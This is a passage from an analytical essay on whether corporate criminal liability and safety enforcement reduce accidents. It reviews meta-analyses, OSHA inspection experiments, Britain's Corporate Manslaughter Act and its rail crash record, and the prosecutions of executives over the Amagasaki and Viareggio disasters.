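Two years later, the same team published a narrower analysis, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), which used 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. Regulatory policy was the only single strategy with a significant deterrent effect on companies, and that result varied with the type of study and the measure of effect. Combinations of strategies had a consistent, significant effect on both individuals and companies. The team recommended regular inspections with some education or cooperation, as part of a wider mix of interventions.

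Combining advice with penalties makes sense in theory. Advice helps companies that break a safety rule because they have never heard of it, and penalties help deter those that have worked out that breaking it is profitable. The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite has long argued for "responsive regulation", in which a regulator starts with persuasion and escalates to punishment when persuasion fails.

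The statistics support this theory less well than they seem to. The 2014 review counted a study as testing multiple treatments if it had merged several interventions into one measure that the reviewers could not separate. One example was adding up managers' answers about the likelihood of prosecution and of inspection. This differs greatly from an experiment in which one regulator combines advice with penalties and another does not. An index of several survey questions also tends to measure a manager's fear of the law more reliably than any single question. More reliable measures produce higher correlations, so some of the advantage of combined measures may reflect better measurement rather than a larger effect.

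*In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) replied that the conclusions were credible within the considerable limits of the data, but objected to the team's call for more consistent measures of corporate crime. Governments care about obedience to workplace safety law mainly because they want fewer deaths, diseases and injuries, so Braithwaite thought researchers should look beyond studies that count offences to studies that count harm. He must be right about safety, because a railway that files more of its forms late but kills fewer passengers has become safer, even though a count of offences would show the opposite.

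Braithwaite also pointed out that the finding leaves open which mixture works and how to combine punishment with persuasion. He had recommended mixtures for years, so his endorsement is not independent evidence. *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, a later article (Braithwaite 2022), argues that corporate criminal responsibility can "contribute profoundly to a good society" as part of a coherent mix that holds to account everyone responsible, including executives, auditors and other firms in the supply chain. The meta-analyses cannot test this claim because they cannot separate criminal responsibility from the rest of the mix.

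### Inspections by lottery

Studies that count injuries can overstate the effect of inspections, because inspectors often visit a workplace just after somebody has been hurt there, and injury rates usually fall after a bad spell whether or not an inspector comes. From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection, which gave researchers a way around this problem.

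Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces picked at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not picked. They used a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes over time in the two groups. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. There was no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

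The team took its injury figures from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers must keep. As Levine (2012) explained in testimony to Congress, inspectors often find incomplete logs and order the employer to improve them, so recorded injuries can rise while the workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported then more than doubled. Harsher penalties can evidently change what companies report as well as what they do, and here they made reporting more honest because OSHA was punishing the failure to report.

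The experiment was not quite as well controlled as its title suggests. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its names, so they built the comparison group by matching on industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited. For these reasons, the Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as moderate. The sample contained only single-site firms with at least ten employees, which are poor models of a large manufacturer or a frontier AI developer.

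The same three researchers later studied a federal programme in which OSHA randomly selected which of the most hazardous sites outside construction to inspect. This sample was far larger, with 13,251 sites from 2001 to 2010. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, selection reduced injuries serious enough to keep someone off work by 3% over four years (p = 0.07, just short of significance). Inspectors never visited about a fifth of the selected sites in that time and later visited 24% of the unselected ones, so the comparison understates the effect of an inspection. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%, and that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by choosing sites better.

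If a penalty works by persuading top management to reform the company, it should also improve safety at sites other than the one where inspectors found the fault. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) includes two American studies that cast doubt on this. In one, inspections at one of a company's sites did not necessarily improve safety at its others. In the other, companies caught breaking the rules in one state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. These companies seem to have learned where inspectors were watching. Most of the penalties were small, however, and a criminal conviction might get more attention from top management.

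Schubert and colleagues also pooled twelve studies and found that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury. The results varied so widely between studies that this average means little, and the two most recent studies showed a reduction of 11%. A reduction of about 10% would fit those two studies and the lotteries.

### Naming the violators

An inspection at one workplace may also frighten neighbouring employers, an effect the California study could not measure. OSHA accidentally created a good test of this in May 2009, when its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. It did not announce the thresholds publicly. The releases went to local newspapers and the trade press, and they could be sharply critical. In April 2009, a regional office already using the $40,000 threshold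 fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and its release suggested that the plant had not made safety part of its culture. The town's newspaper ran the story the same day.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used regression discontinuity to measure how press releases about safety penalties affect nearby workplaces. A workplace with penalties of $41,000 is probably much like one with penalties of $39,000, but only the first gets a press release, so the study compared what happened around each kind. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Weaker effects extended to fifty kilometres, and injuries also fell. By comparison, earlier research suggested that a typical inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site itself by up to 48%.

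Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. This figure deserves some caution, since a 2017 draft by Johnson put it at 40 or more. Even at the lower figure, publicity would cost far less than inspections with the same effect. The sample covered roughly 150,000 inspections, but only about 1% exceeded the threshold for a press release, according to IDP's *What are the impacts of disclosing workplace safety violations by companies?*, a summary from a Brazilian college. The estimate depends on the small share of cases close to that threshold.

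The improvement occurred only where trade unions were strong. Johnson attributes this to workers using the bad news to demand safer conditions, and to nearby employers acting first to avoid the same demands. The threat of a fine was probably not the main cause, since areas with strong and weak unions faced the same federal fines. According to Duke University's Sanford School of Public Policy, a former head of OSHA recalled company lawyers telling him that their clients feared a press release more than a penalty.

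Convictions and deferred prosecution agreements also attract publicity, often far more of it. If publicity accounts for most of the deterrence, a settlement covered in the newspapers might deter nearly as well as a verdict, and a large fine that nobody hears about might achieve little. But publicity should deter less where workers and customers cannot easily punish the company themselves.

### Do the penalties matter?

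Inspections bring advice and attention as well as the threat of a fine. Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues (2016) tried to separate these effects in *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety*, selecting 43 studies of sufficient quality from 11,947 citations. Their employer, the Canadian Institute for Work & Health, reported strong evidence that inspections with penalties reduce injuries and that inspections without penalties do not.

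This comparison is biased, so it is weaker evidence for deterrence than it appears. Inspectors impose penalties where they find violations, so a workplace that was not penalized may have had little to correct, and its injury rate would be unlikely to fall much. Penalized workplaces may also have been having an unusually bad year and would have improved anyway. Only an experiment that randomly waived fines for some violators could settle whether penalties reduce injuries, and few regulators would agree to that.

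Other reviewers have been less confident. *Occupational safety and health enforcement tools for preventing occupational diseases and injuries*, a 2013 Cochrane review, describes the effect of fines as uncertain and rates the quality of the evidence on enforcement as low to very low. Schubert and colleagues cite studies in which high penalties improved safety and low ones did not, which fits the theory that a penalty must exceed the gain from the offence to deter it. They also cite an American study in which states with more inspections and consultations had fewer workplace deaths, while states with higher average penalties did not. That result would fit Becker's observation that the chance of punishment matters more than its severity.

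All of these studies test enforcement in general, and none of the experiments varies the rule for attributing fault to a company. Neither of the two meta-analyses reports a separate result for aggregate fault. American safety inspectors can usually fine an employer for a hazard without proving that anyone had a guilty mind, so they do not need the collective knowledge doctrine. A direct test would compare companies that face the same inspectors and maximum fines under different attribution rules. Canada's 2003 reform, which lets courts combine the conduct of several employees, could in principle allow such a test if researchers compared Canadian companies before and after the reform with similar companies elsewhere.

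### Too few disasters to count

Such a comparison would need enough accidents to detect an effect. The federal lottery covered more than 13,000 of the country's most dangerous workplaces, where injuries happen every year, and a change of 3% was still hard to detect. Lawmakers usually extend corporate liability because of train crashes, explosions and defective products, which are far rarer than workplace injuries.

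Suppose a railway has a fatal crash once every five years on average, and a new law halves the risk. If crashes happen independently of each other, and the law had in fact done nothing, the chance of no crash in T years would be

e^(−T/5)

which falls to 5% when T is 15. A statistician would therefore need fifteen years without a single crash before ruling out luck at the usual standard. But the safer railway still crashes once a decade on average, so it has only a 22% chance of getting through fifteen years unharmed. The law works, and the statistician will probably miss it.

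She needs about 97 years of data to have at least an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. In that time, an unchanged railway would average 19 crashes and have a 5% chance of 12 or fewer. A railway with half the risk would average just under ten and have about an 80% chance of 12 or fewer. But 97 years is enough only if she knows the old crash rate exactly. If she has to estimate it from the railway's own history, she needs roughly 180 years of data from before the law and another 180 from after it.

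Simple comparisons of the years before and after a law can also mislead in the opposite direction, because legislators tend to act just after a disaster. If Parliament passes a law immediately after a crash on the same railway, the five years ending with that crash will contain two crashes on average, the one that prompted the law and one other. The next five years will contain one on average even if the law does nothing, so crashes will seem to have halved.

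Because disasters are rare, researchers can instead count more common events, such as violations or minor injuries. But a company can prevent many falls and cut hands without fixing the faults that cause an explosion. The heater company's own staff may never have been hurt, and its injury record would not have revealed the carbon monoxide risk.

The alternative is to pool many companies. Thirty-six similar railways, each with records for five years before the law and five after, would provide the 180 years needed for each period, but few countries have that many. A comparison group that the law did not cover would require even more data. Fatal accidents across a whole economy are common enough for this approach, as in a difference-in-differences study of South Korea's law on chief executives and fatal accidents.

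## British rail crashes and the corporate manslaughter Act

Britain is a good place to study whether holding companies liable for their aggregate fault affects safety. In 2007 Parliament created a form of manslaughter that only organisations can commit, after prosecutors had failed to convict large companies over a series of disasters. Records of fatal train accidents cover the forty years before the change and most of the years since.

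### Southall

At 1.15 pm on 19 September 1997, a high-speed train from Swansea to London passed a red signal at Southall, in west London, and hit a freight train that was crossing its path. The crash killed seven passengers and injured 151 people. The train had two devices meant to stop it passing a red signal: the Automatic Warning System, common in Britain since the 1950s, and Automatic Train Protection, which only Great Western Trains, the company running the service, was trying out. Both were off, according to Lord Justice Rose's (2000) judgment in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999*. The driver, alone in the cab, remembered a green signal and then a red one. He had missed two yellow warnings in between, and he covered the last 3,600 metres in little more than a minute, at an average of 116 mph.

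The driver knew that neither device was working, but the crash had other causes within the company. The power car at the back of the train had a working warning system, and staff could have put it in front by turning the train round at Swansea. A barrister at the public inquiry, quoted in The Independent, believed that Great Western had heard about the defect and done nothing. The line from Bristol to Paddington was equipped with Automatic Train Protection, but nobody had switched it on. No second person was in the cab to notice the yellow signals. These were separate decisions, and a different choice in any one of them might have prevented the crash.

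Prosecutors charged Great Western with seven counts of manslaughter. In June 1999 the trial judge ruled that the company could be convicted only through the guilt of a person whom the law identified with it. The driver was the only employee prosecuted, and he was far too junior to meet that test, so the manslaughter case collapsed. The company then pleaded guilty to an offence under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and the judge fined it £1.5 million for "a serious fault of senior management".

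The Attorney General asked the Court of Appeal whether the ruling was right. The court held that gross negligence manslaughter does not require proof of the defendant's state of mind, because the test is how far the conduct fell below a proper standard. But it also held that a company could be convicted only if some identified person's own conduct was grossly negligent, because the identification doctrine applies to a company's conduct as well as its state of mind. A jury therefore could not convict a company such as Great Western just because it lacked a safe system for running trains.

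As a fallback, the prosecution argued that a jury could add together a series of minor management failures until they amounted to gross negligence. The court answered: "We reject the suggestion that aggregation has any proper role to play." It pointed out that the Law Commission's draft bill on management failure, published almost four years earlier, would have been unnecessary if the prosecution were right. It left any change in the law to Parliament. The result favoured large companies, where neglect of safety may be spread over a dozen managers, over one-man firms, where the person who neglects safety is also the directing mind.

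Great Western was still convicted of a crime under the 1974 Act, which requires an employer to protect the public from risks created by its business, so far as is reasonably practicable. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any individual was guilty. A court could therefore already punish a rail company for the failings of its system as a whole, but could not convict it of manslaughter on that basis. The 2007 Act added a more serious charge, but because rail companies already faced prosecution, we should expect only limited extra deterrence from it.

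### Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield

On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, a few miles from Southall, and hit a Great Western express almost head-on at a combined speed of 210 km/h. Thirty-one people died, including both drivers. Railway Gazette, reporting on Lord Cullen's inquiry, traced the crash to an unsafe track and signalling layout that British Rail had adopted when it rebuilt the approaches to Paddington between 1989 and 1992. Thames Trains had also decided in 1998 not to fit its trains with automatic train protection, and had trained the driver badly after hiring him in February 1999. The three failings were spread over about a decade, and British Rail no longer ran the railway by the time of the crash.

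A rail disintegrated at Hatfield in 2000, causing a fatal derailment. Railtrack owned the line and a contractor, Balfour Beatty, inspected it. One expert told BBC News that poor communication between the two had left the rail unrepaired. Balfour Beatty pleaded guilty under the 1974 Act and the judge fined it £10 million, which the company appealed as excessive (*Regina v Balfour Beatty Rail Infrastructure Services Ltd*, 2006). No company was convicted of manslaughter over Southall or Hatfield. But the Hatfield fine was more than six times the one for Southall, which shows that judges were already punishing rail companies more severely before Parliament acted.

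### What prosecutors must prove

The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 came into force in April 2008. Prosecutors must show that the organisation owed the dead person a duty of care, as a railway does to its passengers, and that the way it managed or organised its activities caused the death. Because of this second element, usually called management failure, the court examines how the company was run instead of looking for one culprit.

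The failure must also be a gross breach of the duty, meaning that the organisation's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Neither an ordinary mistake in a well-run company nor a safety system that was merely worse than average is enough.

Finally, the way senior management ran the company's activities must have been a substantial element in the breach. The Act defines senior management much as Britain's newer senior manager test does, but it doesn't require any single senior manager to have been grossly negligent. A jury can therefore combine the failings of several, which the Court of Appeal had refused to allow. Ma and Ryder object that in a decentralised company, where committees at several levels share decisions, it can still be hard to prove that senior managers contributed substantially to the breach.

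Great Western would have faced a much greater risk of conviction under this test, because the judge had already blamed its senior management. A jury might find a gross breach by the heater company if senior managers had designed its launch process so that nobody compared the burners, the software and the customers. The company would probably avoid conviction if a middle manager had designed the process and nobody senior had reason to examine it.

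The Act creates no personal liability, but prosecutors can still charge individuals with ordinary manslaughter or safety offences. After two employees of the feed company Greenfeeds drowned in a tanker of pig feed, the company was fined £2 million for corporate manslaughter in 2022. A senior manager was sentenced to thirteen years in prison for gross negligence manslaughter, and her husband, a director, was sentenced to twenty months. Ma and Ryder think leaving individuals out of the Act may weaken its deterrent effect on decision-makers.

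### Few convictions, mostly of small firms

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Prosecutions relating to Corporate Manslaughter* lists forty prosecutions between 2011 and 2023, of which twenty-nine ended in a guilty verdict or plea. There were eight cases in 2015, the most in any year, and none in 2018 or 2019. *Deadly oversight* (Holder, 2024) reports a later count of thirty-two convictions. *Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), a review by the law firm Kingsley Napley, includes three newer cases, which bring the total to at least thirty-five convictions by August 2026.

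Holder, a safety activist who campaigned for a corporate homicide law, recalls that campaigners expected about forty-five prosecutions a year, but there have been about three a year. Nearly three people a week die at work in Britain, so around one death in fifty leads to a prosecution under the Act. Many workplace deaths involve no gross breach, but a company weighing the risk of prosecution would still find it small.

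Almost all the companies convicted under the Act by 2020 were small, according to the British Safety Council's *Is the corporate manslaughter regime now redundant*. In a small firm, prosecutors can find a senior manager who was close to the fatal work. In *R v Lion Steel*, an early case under the Act, Judge Gilbart said the prosecution's case against the company was effectively the same as its case against the three directors. So the Act has mostly been used to convict the kind of company that could also be convicted under the old identification doctrine.

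The organisations whose recent convictions Kingsley Napley describes include waste companies, a nursery and UK Athletics, but no railway company. The fines it lists for corporate manslaughter run from £450,000 to £2 million. Sentencing guidelines suggest £300,000 to £7.5 million, with more for very large organisations, so the largest fine listed is well below the top of the range.

### Fifty years of fatal train accidents

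Andrew Evans of Imperial College London has listed every fatal collision, derailment and overrun on the national network since 1967, leaving out trams and most collisions with road vehicles. His *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (2020) counts 81 accidents and 321 deaths up to 2019. He also judged which accidents automatic train protection would have prevented, chiefly those in which a train passed a red signal or was speeding.

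| Period | Preventable by train protection | Other | All, per billion train-km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967–1971 | 9 | 16 | 11.1 |
| 1972–1976 | 7 | 7 | 6.4 |
| 1977–1981 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |
| 1982–1986 | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 1987–1991 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 |
| 1992–1996 | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1997–2001 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2002–2006 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2007–2011 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 2012–2016 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2017–2019 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

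Many people blamed privatisation for the three accidents of 1997 to 2001, at Southall, Ladbroke Grove and Hatfield, which came soon after the government sold British Rail. But Evans (2007), in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, found that the private railway had fewer accidents of every class than his benchmark predicted. Only the number of deaths in collisions and derailments was higher than expected, because Ladbroke Grove was so severe.

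The Act took effect in April 2008, and Evans's list includes no fatal accidents from then until the end of 2019. The period without fatal accidents had begun slightly earlier, after a derailment at Grayrigg in 2007, and it ended with a derailment at Carmont, in Scotland, in 2020. A passenger died when two trains collided at Talerddig, in Wales, in October 2024, according to the *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* from RSSB, the rail industry's safety body.

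To judge the Act, one needs to know how many accidents there would have been without it. A curve fitted only to Evans's figures for 1967 to 2006 falls by about 6% a year. Extended to 2024, with traffic after 2019 held at its 2019 level, it predicts 5.7 fatal accidents from 2008 onwards. There were two. If accidents happen at random, the chance of two or fewer is

e^(−5.7) × (1 + 5.7 + 5.7²/2) ≈ 0.08

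or about one in thirteen. The curve is itself uncertain, which weakens the evidence further. Safety may have improved faster after 2007 than before, but the railway could also have carried on improving at its old pace and had some luck.

Several things besides the Act could explain any acceleration. After the Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes, Lord Cullen and Professor John Uff examined the train protection and warning system, which the industry was already installing. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry* reports that they found weaknesses in it but wanted the installation, due for completion in 2003, to continue. Between 2002 and 2019, no fatal accident occurred that full train protection would have prevented, so the equipment probably saved lives.

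However, train protection cannot explain most of the long decline, because more than three-fifths of the fall in the accident rate between 1967–1971 and 2002–2006 came from a drop in accidents that it could not have prevented, such as derailments on broken track. By the time the Act came into force, Network Rail had replaced Railtrack as owner of the track, and the Office of Rail and Road had become the safety regulator. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which looks for causes without assigning blame, began work in October 2005, according to the Department for Transport. These reforms and the Act came so close together that accident totals cannot be used to separate their effects.

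Railways elsewhere in Europe improved at a similar pace. Another of Evans's papers, summarised by PACTS, a British transport safety council, found that fatal collisions and derailments per train-kilometre fell by 5.5% a year from 1990 to 2015 across the European Union, Norway and Switzerland. The mix of causes hardly changed, so no single remedy seems to have been responsible. The other countries did not share Britain's manslaughter law, which makes the Act look still less important. The Office of Rail and Road credits good safety to investment, leadership, innovation, cooperation between organisations and learning from mistakes. It does not list prosecution, although it prosecutes rail companies itself and had as much reason to mention that as to flatter the industry.

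### Croydon and Carmont

The tram crash at Croydon, in south London, shows in more detail how managers behaved while the Act was in force. Early on 9 November 2016, a tram left a dark tunnel at about three times the permitted speed, overturned on a sharp bend and killed seven passengers. Only one of the sixty-nine people on board escaped injury. The driver thought he was travelling in the opposite direction. A jury acquitted him in June 2023. Fraser (2023), in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Fraser*, called him one of the network's best and safest drivers and said the same thing could have happened to any of the other drivers.

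Transport for London (TfL), a public body, looked after the track and the tunnel, and a private company, Tram Operations Limited, employed the drivers. In 2007 an engineer warned that drivers might become disoriented in the tunnel and asked for more signs. He repeated the warning in 2008, the year he retired, and nobody acted on it. In June 2008 the operator's safety committee noted that many of the tunnel lights were not working and agreed that the lighting should improve, but again nothing happened. The operator's head of safety did not think it was the company's job to suggest improvements to infrastructure that TfL controlled, although the company's contract required it to report on safety to TfL.

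No one ever assessed the risk of a tram derailing at high speed. According to Transport for London's *Mitigation Note* (2023), managers and a consultant at a 2008 workshop had a list of forty-two hazards that included a tram overturning, but they decided to count overturning as a kind of derailment. There is no evidence that anyone assessed it separately afterwards. The operator's managers discussed the missing risk assessment repeatedly in meetings in 2014 and 2015. In one set of minutes, someone changed "Route Risk Assessment" to "Route Hazard Assessment", a less thorough document that already existed but was years out of date. The committee eventually marked the item "closed", and Fraser inferred that it had understood what the change in wording meant.

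Nine days before the Croydon crash, another tram took the same bend so fast that its wheels lifted off the track. A passenger emailed TfL that day saying she had nearly died. TfL passed the message to the operator, which replied asking for more details. The driver had not reported the incident, perhaps because he, like other drivers, feared disciplinary proceedings. The regulator had suggested changing the self-reporting system some time before the crash, but the operator had not changed it. Economists who study corporate liability worry that punishment makes people hide information, and Croydon is a good example, although the threat came from the employer rather than the criminal law.

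Prosecutors did not charge either organisation with manslaughter. Both pleaded guilty under the 1974 Act in June 2022, and in July 2023 Fraser fined TfL £10 million and the operator £4 million, as ITV News' *Tram operators fined £14 million over Croydon disaster that claimed seven lives* (2023) reported. TfL's fine would have been £15 million without its guilty plea, according to Out-Law News. The £10 million fine was still five times the largest corporate manslaughter fine that Kingsley Napley lists, because the penalty depends heavily on the organisation's size. Fraser acknowledged that TfL would pay with public money and that the operator might raise fares, so the travelling public could bear much of the cost.

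The most visible safety changes came more than five years before the fines. Accident investigators issued urgent advice while they were still working on their preliminary findings, and four British tramways then put up extra signs. TfL argued in mitigation that its old signs had met the industry's standards and that the regulator had approved the tramway. Before the crash, only Manchester had done more than put a standard speed sign at the start of a restriction, and it had done so at six dangerous locations. The whole industry had underestimated the danger, and the extra signs corrected part of the problem.

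Carmont also led to a fine under safety law, this time for Network Rail, not a homicide conviction. The 2007 offence is called corporate homicide in Scotland, and the Scottish Trades Union Congress found no recorded prosecution for it since 2008, according to RoSPA, an accident prevention charity. The companies that run Britain's railways and tramways still face prosecution mainly under the 1974 Act.

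### Did the Act change boardrooms?

The best argument that the Act made companies safer starts with its senior management test. A board that wants to avoid a manslaughter conviction needs to know how its managers organise dangerous work, and needs records to prove that it asked. The word "manslaughter" should also attract more publicity than a safety offence, and American evidence suggests that employers respond strongly to bad publicity. A company might therefore improve its safety management even if the chance of prosecution is low, and conviction figures would not show the improvement. Kingsley Napley, a law firm that sells advice on avoiding such prosecutions, says the Act has had "a transformative effect on how businesses operate", but offers no measurements.

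Holder thinks the Act failed but that the campaign for it saved lives. Deaths among construction workers fell from 151 in 1990 to 51 a year by the early 2020s, and he attributes part of the fall to the threat of jail for negligent bosses. But Parliament passed the Act seventeen years into that period, and nobody can be jailed under it. If Holder is right, the figures are better evidence for personal liability than for corporate liability.

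The Croydon minutes are the best direct evidence that the Act did not change how boards behave. They cover one company and one hazard, but the operator's managers began postponing their risk assessment six years after the Act came into force, and such a delay was the sort of management failure that Parliament had in mind. Larger fines are a more plausible source of pressure on big companies. A sentencing guideline for all safety offences took effect in February 2016, and over the next three years courts imposed more than seventy fines above £1 million, over twice the number of corporate manslaughter convictions between 2008 and 2020.

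## Rail executives on trial in Japan, Italy and Canada

British prosecutors mostly charged the companies that ran the trains. After three deadlier disasters in Japan, Italy and Canada, prosecutors charged individuals, from a train's engineer up to the head of a national railway, and one chief executive went to prison.

### Amagasaki: one curve among two thousand

On 25 April 2005, a commuter train near Amagasaki, in western Japan, entered a curve with a 70 km/h speed limit at about 116 km/h. The train derailed and its front cars hit an apartment building, killing 106 passengers and the 23-year-old driver.

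The driver probably braked late because he was distracted. According to *Legislation Governing Railway Safety in Japan*, a transport ministry presentation (Adachi, 2025), he was listening to the conductor talk to the dispatcher and thinking up excuses for an earlier delay. His employer, JR West, sent drivers who made mistakes on "day-shift retraining", which drivers regarded as a punishment. The timetable was also tight, and the accident commission's draft report, as described by The Japan Times (2007), pointed to management's heavy pressure on him. Fear of discipline may have distracted him, just as it may have stopped a driver at Croydon from reporting a near miss.

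JR West had made the curve dangerous when it rebuilt the track to run more trains through to a new line, cutting the curve's radius from 600 metres to 304. Prosecutors calculated that a rapid train would now tip over on the curve at 105 to 110 km/h, below the 120 km/h limit on the straight track just before it. A driver who kept to that limit but forgot to brake for the curve could therefore overturn. An improved automatic train stop (ATS), which slows a speeding train, would have prevented this. JR West was already installing it one line at a time, and it came into use on this line two months after the crash.

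Bereaved relatives later examined the disaster jointly with JR West. One of them, the planning consultant Yasakazu Asano, thought relatives had a duty to find out why it had happened, according to an obituary by Doi, Miyamoto and Iwasaki (2026), *浅野弥三一さん、巨大企業を動かした信念*. The joint inquiry found that the company had planned its ATS programme separately from its faster trains and new timetables. Nishimoto (2022), in *企業の刑事責任とCorporate Moral Agency*, concludes that nobody noticed the danger because engineers and senior managers worked apart, which was also the failure at the heater company.

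In July 2009, prosecutors indicted only the former safety director. He knew that a freight train had derailed on a curve on another line, and had said something to the effect that ATS would have prevented it. The Kobe District Court acquitted him in 2012. Prosecutors declined to charge the three men who had served as president between 1992 and the crash. But in Japan, a panel of citizens can force a prosecution by voting for it twice (Kitagawa, 2014, *Railway Accidents and the power of prosecution*), and a panel did so in this case. Court-appointed lawyers then prosecuted the three former presidents and lost at every level, ending with the Supreme Court in June 2017.

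The charge was professional negligence causing death and injury, on the theory that each president should have ordered his head of railway operations to fit ATS on this curve. Negligence requires that the defendant could have foreseen the harm. *ＪＲ西日本脱線転覆事故と死傷結果の予見可能性* (Maeda, 2017), a professor's commentary on the ruling, explains why the judges thought the presidents could not have foreseen it. No law required ATS on curves, most railways had not fitted it there, and none chose sites by calculating the risk of overturning. JR West left such decisions to the head of railway operations, so its presidents rarely saw information about individual curves. The company had more than 2,000 similar curves, and nobody there seems to have thought this one especially dangerous.

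The prosecuting lawyers replied that it was enough to know that a train would derail if its driver went much too fast. The court disagreed. A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this point. Suppose each of 2,000 curves has one chance in 100,000 of causing a fatal derailment in any year. Nobody would lose sleep over any one of them, but the chance of at least one such derailment in 25 years is

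1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39

A president could therefore easily foresee a disaster without being able to say where it would happen. The court required him to foresee it at Amagasaki, because he was charged with neglecting the curve there.

Demanding something so specific makes sense, because every railway president knows that trains can crash. If that knowledge were enough, all of them would be guilty after any crash that better equipment could have prevented. Maeda thinks the acquittals were right under existing Japanese law, but he finds considerable force in the objection that executives who neglect safety research become harder to convict. If JR West had ranked its curves by risk, the ranking might have led to its presidents' conviction. So economists' worry that liability discourages companies from looking for faults also applies to individual executives, even when the offence is negligence.

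Maeda suggested that a company running something as dangerous as a nuclear plant might be treated differently if it had never simulated an earthquake or tsunami. Japanese courts have since acquitted the former executives of the company that ran the Fukushima plant. According to Claims Journal's *Japan Court Acquits Utility Executives in Fukushima Disaster* (2023), the Tokyo High Court held that nobody could have foreseen a tsunami of that size. The Supreme Court later made the acquittals final.

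Company presidents can be convicted over fatal accidents in Japan. In May 2026 the Tokyo High Court upheld the conviction of a bus operator's president over a 2016 crash at Karuizawa that killed fifteen people (Adnkronos, *Bus Operators Found Guilty Again over 2016 Crash in Karuizawa*, 2026). But Hiroshi Yasuhara, a retired judge who advises bereaved families, said that higher-ranking officials are harder to hold criminally responsible after major accidents (quoted in Japan Today, *The latest court decision showed the reality that the higher corporate officials*).

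### The offence that the families drafted

Japan's Penal Code has no provision for punishing companies, so with the driver dead and the executives acquitted, nobody was held criminally responsible for Amagasaki. JR West has accepted much of the blame. In *JR西日本の安全管理体制構築に向けた取組み* (Inoue, 2025), one of its vice-presidents says that management had concentrated on financial results and that the company had no system for ensuring safety across the whole organisation. A British jury could consider such evidence in a corporate manslaughter trial, but Japanese law had no comparable charge.

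The Japan Times (2017) reported that the acquittals prompted calls for reform. Shigemi Omori, whose daughter died in the crash, leads a group of bereaved relatives and lawyers that has drafted a new offence. Under the draft, if an employee negligently caused a death in the course of the company's business, a court could fine the company up to ¥5 million or, at the court's discretion, up to the value of the company's net assets. The company could avoid liability by proving that it had taken proper precautions. Shifting the burden of proof to the company would also give it a reason to explain in open court what it had done.

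The draft might still not have led to JR West's conviction over Amagasaki. Prosecutors would start with the driver's negligence, then attribute to JR West a failure of supervision by someone senior enough to represent the company. Nishimoto cites several scholars who doubt this would work, because the courts had already found that the senior people were not negligent. The heater company would be even less likely to be convicted, because the draft requires at least one negligent employee and the company's three employees acted reasonably. The campaigners recognise this limitation and want Japan to study Britain's corporate manslaughter Act as a possible next step.

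### The regulator acted first

On 2 May 2005, a week after the crash, Japan's transport minister announced that the line could not reopen without the newer ATS, according to a timeline in the Japan Transport Safety Board's *事故発生からの経過* (2010). The announcement came more than four years before the first indictment. The ministry later made ATS compulsory on curves. A revised Railway Business Act also requires every railway to appoint an executive as chief safety officer, whose views top management must respect, and raises the fines for companies that disobey safety orders.

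These measures came from the regulator, although police and prosecutors may have added to the pressure for them. The measures also weaken two of the presidents' best defences. A railway can no longer argue that the law does not require ATS on curves, and its president will find it harder to tell a criminal court that nobody told him about the danger, because regulation can itself give him that knowledge.

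The accident commission identified the pressure on drivers, but JR West's conduct harmed the commission's work. A review published by the Japan Transport Safety Board, *事故の再発防止に資する事故調査システムのあり方*, examined the company's approaches to commission members and its failure to submit some documents. This conduct shook public trust in the investigation. It doesn't prove that JR West acted out of fear of prosecution, since the company was also concerned about its reputation and a great deal of compensation.

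### Viareggio: a prison sentence after seventeen years

On the evening of 29 June 2009, a freight train carrying liquefied petroleum gas derailed just after passing through Viareggio station, in Tuscany. The gas escaped and exploded, killing 32 people and injuring about a hundred. Mauro Moretti was the chief executive of the state railway company, Ferrovie dello Stato, and had run Rete Ferroviaria Italiana, the company in charge of the track. Courts issued seven judgments in his case.

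| Year | Court | Result for Moretti |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Trial court | Seven years in prison |
| 2019 | Florence Court of Appeal | Seven years again |
| 2021 | Court of Cassation | Manslaughter convictions quashed, new appeal ordered |
| 2022 | Florence Court of Appeal | Five years |
| 2024 | Court of Cassation | Guilt upheld, sentence sent back |
| 2025 | Florence Court of Appeal | Five years again |
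| 2026 | Court of Cassation | Five years, now final |

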